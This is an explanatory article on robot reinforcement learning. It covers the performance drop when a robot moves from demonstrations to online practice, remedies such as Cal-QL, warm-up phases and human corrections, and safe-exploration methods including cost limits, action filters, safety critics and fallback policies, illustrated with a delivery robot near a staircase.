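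| Source of the examples | Average example | Best example | Person steering carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 110 | 92 | 72 |
| Person with a joystick | 189 | 154 | 105 |

The joystick examples were slow because the driver added wiggles and wrong turns to show the learner more of the corridor. Ten examples were enough before the handover, and the learned policy again came to match careful steering. Smart and Kaelbling attribute the faster learning to the variety of human driving. The corridors also differed in length, so the two experiments do not isolate this effect.

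### Driving around an obstacle

On the obstacle course, the robot drove at a constant 0.1 metres per second and learned only how to steer. A person supplied all the examples with a joystick. The program counted any approach within 10 centimetres of an obstacle as a collision, so the robot could learn the penalty without hitting anything.

With no obstacle in the way, five examples were enough for the robot to reach the goal from all ten test positions. After the handover, it matched careful steering within five training runs.

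Adding one obstacle made the task much harder, because the state now had four variables instead of two. The robot needed 15 examples before it reached the goal, and then it succeeded from only two of the ten positions. Its success rate kept rising, apart from one lapse soon after the handover, until it could reach the goal from every position. By then, the number of steps it took did not differ significantly from the number needed with careful steering.

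The robot soon learned from the penalty not to drive at the obstacle, but the goal was farther away, so the reward took more runs to propagate back through the value estimates. In the meantime, the robot swerved around the obstacle and got lost.

Smart plotted the value estimates from early in training for a robot with an obstacle half a metre ahead. Driving straight had a negative value, while the sharpest turns had values close to zero. A value of zero meant that the learner did not predict that the turn would lead to the goal, but this was still better than a collision.

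### The drop after handover

In almost every set of experiments, the learned policy got worse just after the handover. In the first corridor, for example, the robot took noticeably more steps in the first test after the handover, then started to improve again after five more training runs.

Smart's explanation is that the learner used its new freedom to explore beyond the examples, and the unfamiliar results disrupted its value estimates for a while. Smart and Kaelbling add that the example runs were fairly predictable, so each contained few new experiences. Runs controlled by the learned policy contained more, and the learner needed time to learn from them.

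The timing of the tests supports this explanation. Before the handover, when the learned policy's estimates came only from the examples, it drove well. It got worse after its own training runs had changed those estimates. Letting the learned policy drive was therefore not enough to cause the drop, and the updates must have contributed. However, random exploratory turns also began at the handover, and the experiments do not show how much of the disruption they caused.

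### The scale of the values

Neural learners often show a similar drop when they move from recorded data to live practice. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026) call it "initial unlearning" in *FORCE* and attribute it to a mismatch in the scale of the value estimates.

Pessimistic offline methods, such as conservative Q-learning, can leave value estimates far below the returns the robot gets. This does little harm while all the estimates are low, because the policy only needs them to rank actions correctly. But when the robot starts to practise, the critic learns the real results of some new actions while its estimates for old ones are still too low, so the ranking can become wrong.

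Suppose a robot's usual grasp succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the critic values it at only 0.2. During practice, the robot tries a clumsier grasp that succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and the critic learns its correct value of 0.4. The critic now rates the clumsy grasp twice as high as the usual one, so training moves the policy towards it. More practice with the usual grasp would correct the low estimate, but by then the policy would already have got worse.

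This cannot fully explain the drop in Smart's experiments, because Hedger was not designed to lower its estimates. Unfamiliar data can disrupt a learner even when its values are on the right scale.

*Cal-QL* (2023) presents a method that corrects the scale with returns observed in the record. It keeps the penalty from conservative Q-learning but stops it from pushing a value below a reference level. As Zhang and colleagues write it, the penalty is

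α × [ average of max(Q(s, a), Q_ref) over the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) of the recorded actions ]

Q_ref is the value of the behaviour that produced the record. While an estimate is above Q_ref, lowering it reduces the penalty, so training pushes it down. Once the estimate is below Q_ref, the maximum equals Q_ref, so lowering the estimate further does not change the penalty.

In the grasping example, suppose the recorded attempts succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The penalty would stop lowering the usual grasp's estimated value at 0.7, so the clumsy grasp, at 0.4, would no longer look better. If they had succeeded only 20 per cent of the time, the penalty could still lower the value to 0.2, and the policy could make the same mistake. Ordinary errors in the critic's targets can also push an estimate below the reference level.

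### Warming up with the policy's own data

*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024) proposes a different remedy, warm-start reinforcement learning (WSRL). It gives the critic suitable data before the policy starts to change, rather than correcting the offline estimates in advance. The pretrained policy first controls the robot for 5,000 steps without updates, and the results go into an empty replay buffer. Learning then begins from this buffer, without the original offline data.

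The warm-up data come from the states the policy visits. They help keep the value estimates from diverging and let the critic and the policy adjust to the new conditions. At ten decisions a second, the warm-up would take a little over eight minutes, during which the robot would not improve. The warm-up also requires a pretrained policy that is safe to run without further training.

Filling the buffer with 5,000 random steps from the offline data would avoid the delay, but it worked less well. The paper suggests that such steps may have little to do with the current task. This was a particular problem in AntMaze, a set of simulated mazes for a four-legged robot, where the offline data covers a wide range of states and actions.

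### Combining the two remedies

The FORCE method, from June 2026, uses both Cal-QL and a warm-up to improve vision-language-action models. It has three stages:

1. *Offline training*: The critic learns from demonstrations with Cal-QL. The policy learns to imitate the demonstrations and to choose actions that the critic values highly.
2. *Warm-up*: The policy collects a small batch of attempts. The critic trains on these together with the demonstrations, still using Cal-QL's penalty. Successful attempts also serve as examples for the policy to imitate.
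3. *Online practice*: Half of the training data comes from demonstrations and successful attempts, and half from all the robot's attempts.

In the third stage, the critic also filters the actions the policy trains on. For a state from an earlier attempt, the program samples several actions from the current policy and averages their estimated values. If the average is higher than the estimated value of the action the robot took, the policy trains on the sampled actions whose values are at least average, giving the most weight to those with the highest values. Otherwise, it trains on the original action. The filter relies on the critic's estimates being accurate, which is one reason to correct the critic first.

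Zhang and colleagues tested the warm-up by removing it on four simulated tasks. Without it, performance dropped as soon as online training began. The table shows how many steps of practice each version needed to reach 80 per cent success:

| Task | Without the warm-up | With the warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking a cube | 28,000 | 18,000 |
| Picking up a cube | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Pushing a cube | 8,000 | 4,000 |
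| Placing a sphere | 30,000 | 20,000 |

Across the four tasks, the warm-up reduced the total from 80,000 steps to 54,000, or by 32.5 per cent.

Correcting the scale of the values helped but was not enough. On six simulated tasks using the same pretrained model, Octo, average success was 15.7 per cent for conservative Q-learning, 45.2 per cent for Cal-QL and 82.3 per cent for FORCE. FORCE's advantage over Cal-QL includes the effects of its filter and other training changes as well as the warm-up.

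On a physical robot arm, online practice raised the average success rate over six tasks from 48.3 to 98.3 per cent and cut the average number of steps from 115.2 to 38.9. No one corrected the arm during practice. It succeeded every time on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and opening a drawer, and 90 per cent of the time on picking up a cup. The physical tests did not include a version without the warm-up, so only the simulations show what the warm-up contributed.

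In *Value as Memory*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that stable online training required a warm-up. Their policy takes the critic's recent predictions as an extra input, which indicates whether the task is progressing or has stalled. This can help when two stages of a task look alike in the camera images.

Training starts with demonstrations, followed by a warm-up and then online practice, with people correcting the robot in both. In the last stage, the robot practises without corrections and learns only from whether each attempt succeeds. The table compares average success rates at the end of training:

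| Version | Box assembly | Laundry folding | Toy bus assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.7% | 88.9% | 76.7% |
| No warm-up | 81.7% | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| Final policy with the critic from the end of the warm-up | 85.0% | 68.9% | 50.0% |

The version without a warm-up had extra rounds of practice with human corrections to make up for the missing data, but it still did worse. The last row shows that a critic can also become outdated. In this system, an outdated critic gives the policy misleading estimates of its progress while the robot is working. In most systems the critic affects only training, so an outdated one would do no harm once the policy was finished.

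### Human corrections

Many robot learners limit the drop by keeping a person involved after the handover. HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), starts with a few demonstrations of one task. A person then watches the robot practise and takes over when it needs correcting. The demonstrations and corrections go into replay buffers, and the critic learns from them off-policy.

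The corrections help keep the value estimates reasonable because they give the critic examples of good actions in states where the policy was failing. Without them, the critic would have to extrapolate from demonstrations in which people rarely got into trouble. In Smart's first phase, a person also drove the robot into awkward positions and out again, but had to guess in advance which positions would matter.

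The drawback is that someone has to watch the robot throughout. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to get more out of each correction by shaping the critic's estimates around the actions that people choose. The paper compares it with HIL-SERL on five physical tasks, including precision assembly and handling soft objects. Each task began with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person then corrected the arm with a hand-held controller.

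π*0.6 learns from corrections as well. On some of its hardest tasks, RECAP roughly halved the failure rate as well as more than doubling the number of jobs completed in a given time. Amin and colleagues ran the robot for 13 hours straight making espresso, and for over two hours folding unfamiliar laundry in a new home. It also assembled boxes for use in a factory.

Its value estimates stay reasonable mainly because the critic learns from the actual returns of completed attempts. But the system needed a lot of human help. Its initial training data included tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. People then demonstrated each new task, labelled the outcome of every attempt and sometimes took over to correct mistakes.

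### Sixteen robots with a shared critic

A group of robots can collect varied experience much faster than one. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) described a system in which 16 two-armed robots practised eight tasks and shared one policy. Four tasks involved restocking a shop. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, each took three to five minutes.

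The critic extends implicit Q-learning, so its targets use only the values of actions in the data. For each state, the program learns how the values of the recorded actions are distributed and takes a high *quantile*, the value that a chosen share of them fall at or below. Suppose five equally common actions have values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.8 quantile is 0.7, and the 0.6 quantile is 0.5.

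The program uses a lower quantile when the values are widely spread, which makes its targets more cautious in uncertain states. It also takes the lower of two critics' estimates and clips the values it learns from to a fixed range.

The system uses the same training formulas offline and online, so the critic's estimates do not have to adjust from a pessimistic scale to a realistic one. It improves the policy by following the slope of these estimates, which could lead to unfamiliar actions. It limits this risk by calculating the slope at actions proposed by the original imitation policy and by penalising the new policy for moving too far from the original.

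Before the robots started practising, the system trained on demonstrations, attempts by earlier policies and recordings of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of data, while people stepped in when they judged it necessary. On the four long tasks, the average scores were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.68 |
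| HG-DAgger, which also imitates corrections and successful attempts | 0.73 |
| RECAP, the training method for π*0.6 | 0.77 |
| Learning while Deploying, offline stage only | 0.79 |
| Learning while Deploying, after online practice | 0.91 |

The final average across all eight tasks was 0.95. On the long tasks, each completed step earned credit, or half credit if it needed a second try, so this average is not quite a success rate. Wang and colleagues had to adapt RECAP to train on several tasks at once, so its score may not reflect how well the original works on a single task.

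### Ninety-six robots without a critic

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) avoids errors in value estimates by not using a critic. Up to 96 robots practised the same task and learned by imitating their own successful attempts.

When a robot failed, the program took up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It then searched the successful attempts for similar moments and trained the policy on those more often. If a robot dropped a charger while packing a phone box, for example, the policy would train more on attempts in which other robots had handled the charger correctly.

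This method has nothing to imitate until a robot succeeds, so the policies began with human demonstrations, followed by practice with human corrections. After that, people stopped demonstrating and correcting, but they still labelled every attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for safety problems. In one day, they did this for 9,834 attempts by 96 robots.

The tests used two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 attempts per task. Average success over five tasks rose from 81.0 to 97.3 per cent. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, compared with an average of 75 per cent for people controlling the robots remotely.

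RECAP also scored 75.0 per cent on phone packing, slightly below the policy it started from. But RECAP is designed to alternate between collecting data and training on it, and here it had only one round of training. The comparison therefore does not show that learning without a critic is better in general.

The number of robots had a large effect. With 16 robots, success at packing phones reached only 86.7 per cent. Each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of group size, so the larger group also collected more data. The experiment does not show whether 16 robots could have done as well by practising six times as long.

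With eight robots, the learned policy was worse than the starting policy on both phone packing and stool assembly. The paper suggests that the smaller group had too few varied successes to cover its failures. The choice of examples also mattered. When 16 robots imitated all their successes equally often, their success rate at packing phones fell from 79.2 to 64.2 per cent. A policy can therefore get worse while learning from its own attempts, even when it uses no value estimates.

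## Keeping the robot's exploratory actions safe

A hypothetical delivery robot has only worked on one flat floor of an office building. It receives a reward of 10 for completing a delivery, which ends the run, and 0 for every other step. Someone props open the door to a staircase, which the robot has never encountered. Its critic estimates the value of driving over the edge at 3.2 and that of the best familiar action at 3.0, so the robot drives over the edge.

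The estimate of 3.2 is well within the limits that the rewards allow, and it may be accurate. If the destination is one floor down, and one fall in three leaves the robot able to drive on and deliver its parcel, the true value is a little over 3. The estimate can be accurate even though the action is dangerous, because the reward formula has no penalty for a fall. If the formula included a penalty, the robot would still normally have to fall to learn about it.

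Suppose the robot's critic has diverged and assigns a value of 50,000 to driving over the edge of the stairs. A floor-facing sensor and a short program that stops the wheels when the floor ahead disappears still prevent a fall. The robot drives to the top of the stairs, stops, and keeps trying to go forward until its battery runs out, without delivering anything.

The robot needs a limit on its actions to keep it off the stairs, and that limit has to hold while the robot is still learning. Better value predictions would make the robot useful, but they would not replace the limit.

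### Four definitions of safe exploration

Researchers state this limit in several ways, which give different answers about the staircase.

*A limit on expected total cost.* The designer gives the robot a second signal, a cost c for each step, and requires every policy it uses to satisfy

expected total of (c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …) ≤ d

Wendl and colleagues use this definition for SOOPER, a method that hands control to a cautious policy when the learned one might exceed the limit. Keeping cost separate from reward prevents a robot from making up for harmful behaviour with a high reward. But the limit applies to the average cost across runs. If a fall has a cost of 100, everything else has a cost of 0 and d is 1, then, ignoring the discount, the limit allows the robot to fall in an average of one run out of a hundred. At that rate, the chance of at least one fall in 100 runs is 63 per cent.

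The designer can instead require *a high probability of never breaking a constraint*. The designer lists forbidden states, and the chance of entering any of them during the whole of learning must stay below a small number δ (delta). If falling down stairs is on the list and δ = 0.01, the delivery robot must have less than a 1% chance of falling at any point in its training. This requirement is much stricter, but it protects the robot from falls only if the designer thought to forbid them.

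Guarantees about expected cost often include a probability too, but it has a different meaning. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER is safe with probability 1 − δ, meaning that the limit on *average* cost holds with that probability, though a single run can still exceed the limit.

Theories of exploration usually assume that a learner can eventually get from any state to any other, a property called *ergodicity*. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough. They define safety as keeping the ability to return. Searching all the policies that meet this definition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for large tasks. Their method therefore searches a smaller set of guaranteed safe policies and may miss a better one. In tests that included a Martian terrain problem,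 it explored better than classical methods.

This definition forbids the fall if the robot cannot climb back up, but allows it if the robot survives and there is a lift at the bottom. It also allows the robot to bump into someone and drive on.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated Mars rover had to check both for dangerous ground and for a way back. The map covered 120 by 70 metres and included a crater. When the rover checked only for a way back, the check ruled nothing out because every place was reachable in its model. When it checked only for dangerous ground, it soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. With both checks, it explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater.

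*Staying in a region of proven stability.* Engineers can sometimes find a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state an energy-like number that falls at every step under a given controller. A robot that starts inside a region bounded by one level of this function cannot leave it and must move towards a chosen resting state. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes how Berkenkamp and colleagues used this idea in 2017. Berkenkamp's program uses a statistical model to prove stability for a small region, gathers data there, and uses the data to enlarge the region. Wendl and colleagues note that the method needs someone to reset the system at every time step.

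For the delivery robot, the region might surround its charging station. The stairs would be outside the region, as long as the model included them. Stability alone would not stop the robot from hitting a person on its way back to the charger.

### Small random changes

The simplest way to limit exploration is to keep it close to what the robot already does, as Smart did by adding occasional random noise to the greedy action.

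Adding noise to the greedy action is only as safe as the greedy action itself. Suppose the delivery robot passes 5 centimetres from the edge of the stairs, and the noise shifts its path by up to 10 centimetres to either side, with every shift equally likely. A quarter of the noisy movements then take it over the edge. Smaller noise would reduce the risk but also slow the search for better actions. On the simulated Martian terrain, a rover that explored at random eventually attempted an unsafe action.

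### Enlarging a known safe area

A more systematic method starts from an area the designer knows is safe and extends it outwards. The robot measures a quantity that indicates danger, such as the slope of the ground, and fits a *Gaussian process* to the measurements. This statistical model predicts the quantity's mean μ and standard deviation σ at each point, and σ grows with distance from the data. The sum μ + βσ is a cautious estimate of the danger, and a larger β makes it more cautious.

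Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, adapted this method for robots whose movements do not always go as planned, for example because their wheels slip. In its basic form, for a map divided into a grid, each round has four steps:

1. *Extend*: Provisionally accept nearby points where the danger should be below the limit.
2. *Check the way back*: Remove any point from which a slip could prevent the robot from returning safely.
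3. *Check the way in*: Remove any point that the robot cannot approach without risking a slip into a rejected area.
4. *Measure*: Drive to an accepted point where the danger is still uncertain, preferably close to a promising route, and update the model.

The first step assumes that the danger changes gradually, by at most L per metre. Suppose the slope limit is 10 degrees, L is 20 degrees per metre, and the cautious estimate of the slope at the robot's position is 2 degrees. The slope can't reach 10 degrees in less than 0.4 metres, so the robot may extend its safe area by 0.4 metres. If it measures another gentle slope there, it can extend the area again.

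On the office floor, a robot that followed this reasoning would go down the stairs. The floor is level right up to the edge, so every slope measurement would look safe until the slope changed abruptly. The robot needs a measurement that gives earlier warning, such as the distance to the nearest drop.

Shinde and colleagues addressed a similar problem in a simulated task where a robot arm had to push past containers without tipping any by more than 18 degrees. The containers looked identical but had different weights and balance. Because a container does not tip until something touches it, the tipping angle alone gives no warning before contact, so the danger measure also included a term that rose as the arm approached a container.

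They compared their method with an earlier one that assumes every movement goes as planned. In the grid test, the robot made its intended movement only 35 per cent of the time and otherwise moved diagonally:

| Test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Broke the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a grid, 80 runs | Earlier method | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Robot with continuous positions, 425 runs | Earlier method | 41.8% | 49.8% |
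| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with caution relaxed when stuck | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Arm among containers, 55 runs | Earlier method | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 81.8% | 3.6% |
| | The same, assuming more random movement | 76.4% | 0% |

Caution can keep the robot from reaching its goal. In the continuous test with a fixed β, the robot neither reached the goal nor broke the limit in about 23 per cent of runs. The relaxed version lowered β by one per cent whenever the robot found nowhere new to aim for. This cut such runs to under 2 per cent but raised the violation rate by about three percentage points. The continuous version also leaves out the check for a way back, so the robot can get stuck. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of its remaining failures to unsuitable settings for the Gaussian process.

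The method was also tried on a physical arm with a spatula attached, which had to get past Pringles cans weighted with rocks and packing foam. The arm reached the far side in both an easy and a hard layout without tipping a can too far. An arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. These trials were demonstrations, too few to give a failure rate.

### Filters that override actions

An *action filter* checks each action the policy outputs before it reaches the motors. If the action could lead to a forbidden state, the filter replaces it, often with the closest safe action.

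Basic physics gives a filter for the staircase. A robot moving at speed v that can brake at a rate b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At a distance D from the edge, its speed must therefore satisfy

v ≤ √(2bD)

If the robot can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, its speed limit half a metre from the edge is about 0.71 metres per second. The limit reduces a policy's command of 1 metre per second to 0.71, whatever its critic predicts.

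The filter depends on its model of the brakes. On a wet floor where the robot brakes only half as hard, stopping from 0.71 metres per second takes one metre, so a robot moving at that speed half a metre from the edge goes over. A designer can assume the weaker braking from the start, but the speed limit at that distance then drops to 0.5 metres per second on dry floors too. Yang and colleagues criticise hand-designed filters for such excessive caution, which can leave a robot with too little room to do its task.

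A filter also affects what the robot learns. The learner should record the action that the motors carried out, since that action caused the result. But it then gets no data on the blocked action, just like a learner that works from a fixed record. Nothing corrects the estimate of 50,000, so the robot keeps selecting the action that would drive it over the edge.

### Learning to predict harm

A designer cannot write a rule for every danger, so some robots learn to predict harm from experience. A *safety critic* works like an ordinary critic but estimates future harm instead of reward. The robot can then block actions with high predicted harm. Yang and colleagues describe Recovery RL, which trains a neural network on earlier data to recognise a safe zone, then uses the network to switch between a task policy and a recovery policy. They point out that the method depends heavily on how much of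 the task the data cover.

A safety critic extrapolates as badly as any other critic. The delivery robot has never fallen, so every cost in its record is 0, and its safety critic will probably predict a cost near 0 for driving over the edge.

A policy that searches for rewarding actions also finds unsafe actions that the safety critic mistakenly rates as safe. Suppose ten actions each have a true expected cost of 0.2, the limit is 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.15 and 0.15. Each action has a one in six chance of passing by mistake. If the policy tries all ten, there is an 84 per cent chance that it finds at least one that passes.

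Pessimism can help here too, but it has to raise cost estimates where data are thin instead of lowering them. SOOPER does this by adding a charge for uncertainty at every step:

pessimistic cost = expected discounted total of (c + λσ)

Here σ is the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks about what will happen next, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If λσ is 0.1 at every step and γ is 0.99, five steps through unfamiliar states add about 0.5 to the predicted cost, and staying in them indefinitely adds 10.

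As with any ensemble, the networks can all make the same wrong prediction. If they were all trained on the same flat floor, they may all predict that it continues beyond the open door, and the pessimistic safety critic then lets the robot through.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost of the run so far to the pessimistic cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action.

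Suppose the cost limit d is 10 and the robot has accumulated a cost of 3 so far in the run. A fast turn on a familiar floor has a predicted cost of 1 and an uncertainty penalty of 1. Without discounting, the total is 5, so the robot makes the turn. Near the unfamiliar door, the penalty for the same turn is 8. The total is then 12, which exceeds d, so the cautious policy takes over. The robot can therefore explore wherever the cautious policy should still be able to keep it safe.

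SOOPER also accounts for the fallback when it trains the learned policy in a simulator built from the robot's data. When a simulated action would trigger the fallback, the run ends and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have collected from there. This encourages the learner to find actions that collect more reward without triggering the fallback. When Wendl and colleagues removed this feature, safety costs remained high on two simulated tasks.

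SOOPER mainly needs to start with a cautious policy that stays within the limit in every version of the world that its initial model allows. The proof also assumes known bounds on how abruptly movements, rewards and costs can change, and a model whose stated uncertainty range includes the truth.

In the race-car experiment, the cautious policy came from a simulator. Wendl and colleagues repeated the test with a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of real driving. In five more repetitions, the car again improved and stayed within the limit. The weight given to a tyre hit depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch counted for much less than a crash.

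The simulations also included disturbances that the proof does not cover, with random errors of up to 0.25 added to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within the limit without a drop in performance, which suggests that a sufficiently cautious starting policy can make up for some errors in the model.

In theory, SOOPER's caution delays learning but does not permanently limit it. Wendl and colleagues proved that the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of runs. In the simplest case, it grows with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs would cut the average loss per run to a tenth. The rate also depends on how hard the robot's movements are to model.

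How much learning slows in practice depends on how the learner handles the safety limit. Another version kept the fallback but trained the policy with a standard method for learning under constraints. It stayed safe but consistently learned more slowly and performed worse.

### Testing each policy against several models

A charge for uncertainty at every step can make a robot more cautious than it needs to be. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw a number of complete models of how the robot might move. They accept a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in all of them:

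expected cost in model m ≤ d − margin, for every m from 1 to M

The policy is safe on the real robot if at least one of the M models is close to reality and the margin covers the remaining difference. If each model has a probability p of being close enough, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)ᴹ. To keep this chance below δ, the program needs

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p)

For p = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is 44 models. But a model has to be right about every state variable at once. If the probability is 0.1 for each of seven variables, p is one in ten million and the program needs about 46 million models. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice. They used 30 models in simulations with Gaussian processes and five in tests with neural networks.

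The method also requires that each policy be expected to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. The robot therefore departs from the most rewarding safe policy only when that policy would teach it too little. Exploration ends once no safe policy meets the minimum. On a simulated pendulum, the method learned faster than an earlier one that spent its first three or five runs only exploring.

The proof requires a policy that is safe, with a margin, in every model that seems possible at the start, and a known bound on how far the initial model can be from the truth. For a test on a remote-controlled race car, the researchers got this starting knowledge by recording 25,000 steps with a safe but slow policy.

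The car then practised for 75 runs in each of three repetitions. The limit allowed light contact with the tyres but not serious crashes. The car earned more reward than the starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that checked only the average prediction of the five networks had higher costs during training, which supports checking each network separately. However, Vignola and colleagues say their proofs do not apply to the neural version, so the evidence for its safety comes from the experiments.

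The extra caution had little effect on learning in simulation. On a pole-balancing task, using more than five networks kept the cost further below its limit but slightly lowered performance. Across five simulated tasks, the method stayed within the limit and achieved higher reward than SOOPER.

Exploring safely can also permanently keep the robot from finding better policies. The proof guarantees a nearly optimal result only among policies that the robot can reach from its starting policy through a series of small, safe changes. Suppose some offices are on the far side of a narrow landing beside the stairs. A fast, direct crossing might be safe, but if every gradual way of learning it passes through a clumsy and dangerous version, the robot may never deliver there.

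### How far a safe zone can grow

Yang and colleagues studied how much of a task a robot can ever explore safely. They define a *feasible zone* as a set of states and actions from which the robot can keep within its constraints forever. Their method, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), starts with an uncertain model that lists every state that might follow each action. It then repeats two steps:

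1. Find the largest zone in which every listed result still leaves the robot with a safe action.
2. Try the actions in that zone, record what happens, and use the results to cross out impossible outcomes elsewhere.

A larger zone provides more data, which rule out more outcomes and so enlarge the zone further. The process ends at an equilibrium, when neither the zone nor the model changes.

The robot has no data from outside the zone, so it must make an assumption to rule out outcomes there. Yang and colleagues proved that the zone cannot grow unless data from inside it provide information about the outside. They assume *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that the results of two actions differ by at most a constant L times the difference between the situations.

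Suppose the delivery robot drives forward for one step from 1 metre away from the edge of the stairs and ends up 0.9 metres away. It has never tried this from 0.8 metres. If L is 1.5, the result from there can differ by at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 metres, so the robot will end up between 0.6 and 1.2 metres from the edge, which is safe. If L is 5, the result can differ by up to 1 metre. The possible outcomes then include going over the edge, so the robot is not allowed to try the action.

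The choice of L turned out to be critical. One simulated task involved controlling an object on a line by changing its speed, and the true value of L was about 1.73:

| Assumed L | Rounds before stopping | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

A slightly high value delayed the robot by two rounds. Setting L about 16 per cent too high stopped exploration almost immediately.

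The results above also depended on the program's initial model, which exactly described how the object behaved in a small area around its resting state. When Yang and colleagues reduced this area to the resting state itself, the program found only 0.04 per cent of the safe zone. Making the rest of the initial model less precise did not shrink the final zone on this task, but it raised the number of rounds from 3 to 11.

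With its default settings, SEE found 52 per cent of the safe zone for a pendulum. It found 96 per cent for a wheeled vehicle avoiding an obstacle, even without an area where the model was exact. It never broke a constraint. All the tests were simulations without randomness, with states and actions divided into small grids. The computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so this form of the method would not suit a robot that learns from camera images.

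### Guarantees that rest on unchecked assumptions

These guarantees all depend on conditions that no one can fully check on a new robot. The proofs treat limits such as L as known constants, but a designer has to estimate them. The delivery robot's data come from a level floor, where small changes in position lead to small changes in the result, so any estimate of L from those data will be too low. The assumed limit then fails at the top of the stairs, where the robot needs it, because moving one centimetre farther there can make the robot fall to the bottom.

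Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value of L and lowering it until the method finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. But their results show that a value only slightly too high can stop exploration. A designer therefore has a strong reason to keep lowering L, and may get no warning that it is too low until the robot has an accident.

One reply is that some assumption is unavoidable. Vignola and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge, no one can certify any policy as safe. A designer who lets a robot explore without restrictions is also making an assumption, namely that nothing the robot tries will do serious harm.

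The assumptions also do not have to be exactly right. Yang and colleagues show that a robot can stay safe even if the model's list of outcomes omits the real one, as long as the worst outcome listed is at least as dangerous. For example, a robot that plans for a 30-centimetre slip towards the stairs is also protected if a passer-by pushes it 20 centimetres towards them. Designers can build in this caution by testing a range of masses and friction levels, or by estimating L from the steepest changes in recorded data. Shinde and colleagues likewise argue that rough but conservative limits can keep a robot safe, although they make it somewhat worse at its task.

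This reply is convincing for dangers that the model underestimates, such as a slippery floor, but less so for dangers that the model omits. The steepest change recorded on a level floor gives no information about stairs. The race-car experiments do not settle the matter. The cars improved safely around the tyres, but the designers had anticipated that hazard, and the cars' initial policies could already avoid it. To avoid a hazard missing from both its data and its model, the delivery robot would need information from elsewhere, such as a map showing the staircase or a sensor facing the floor.
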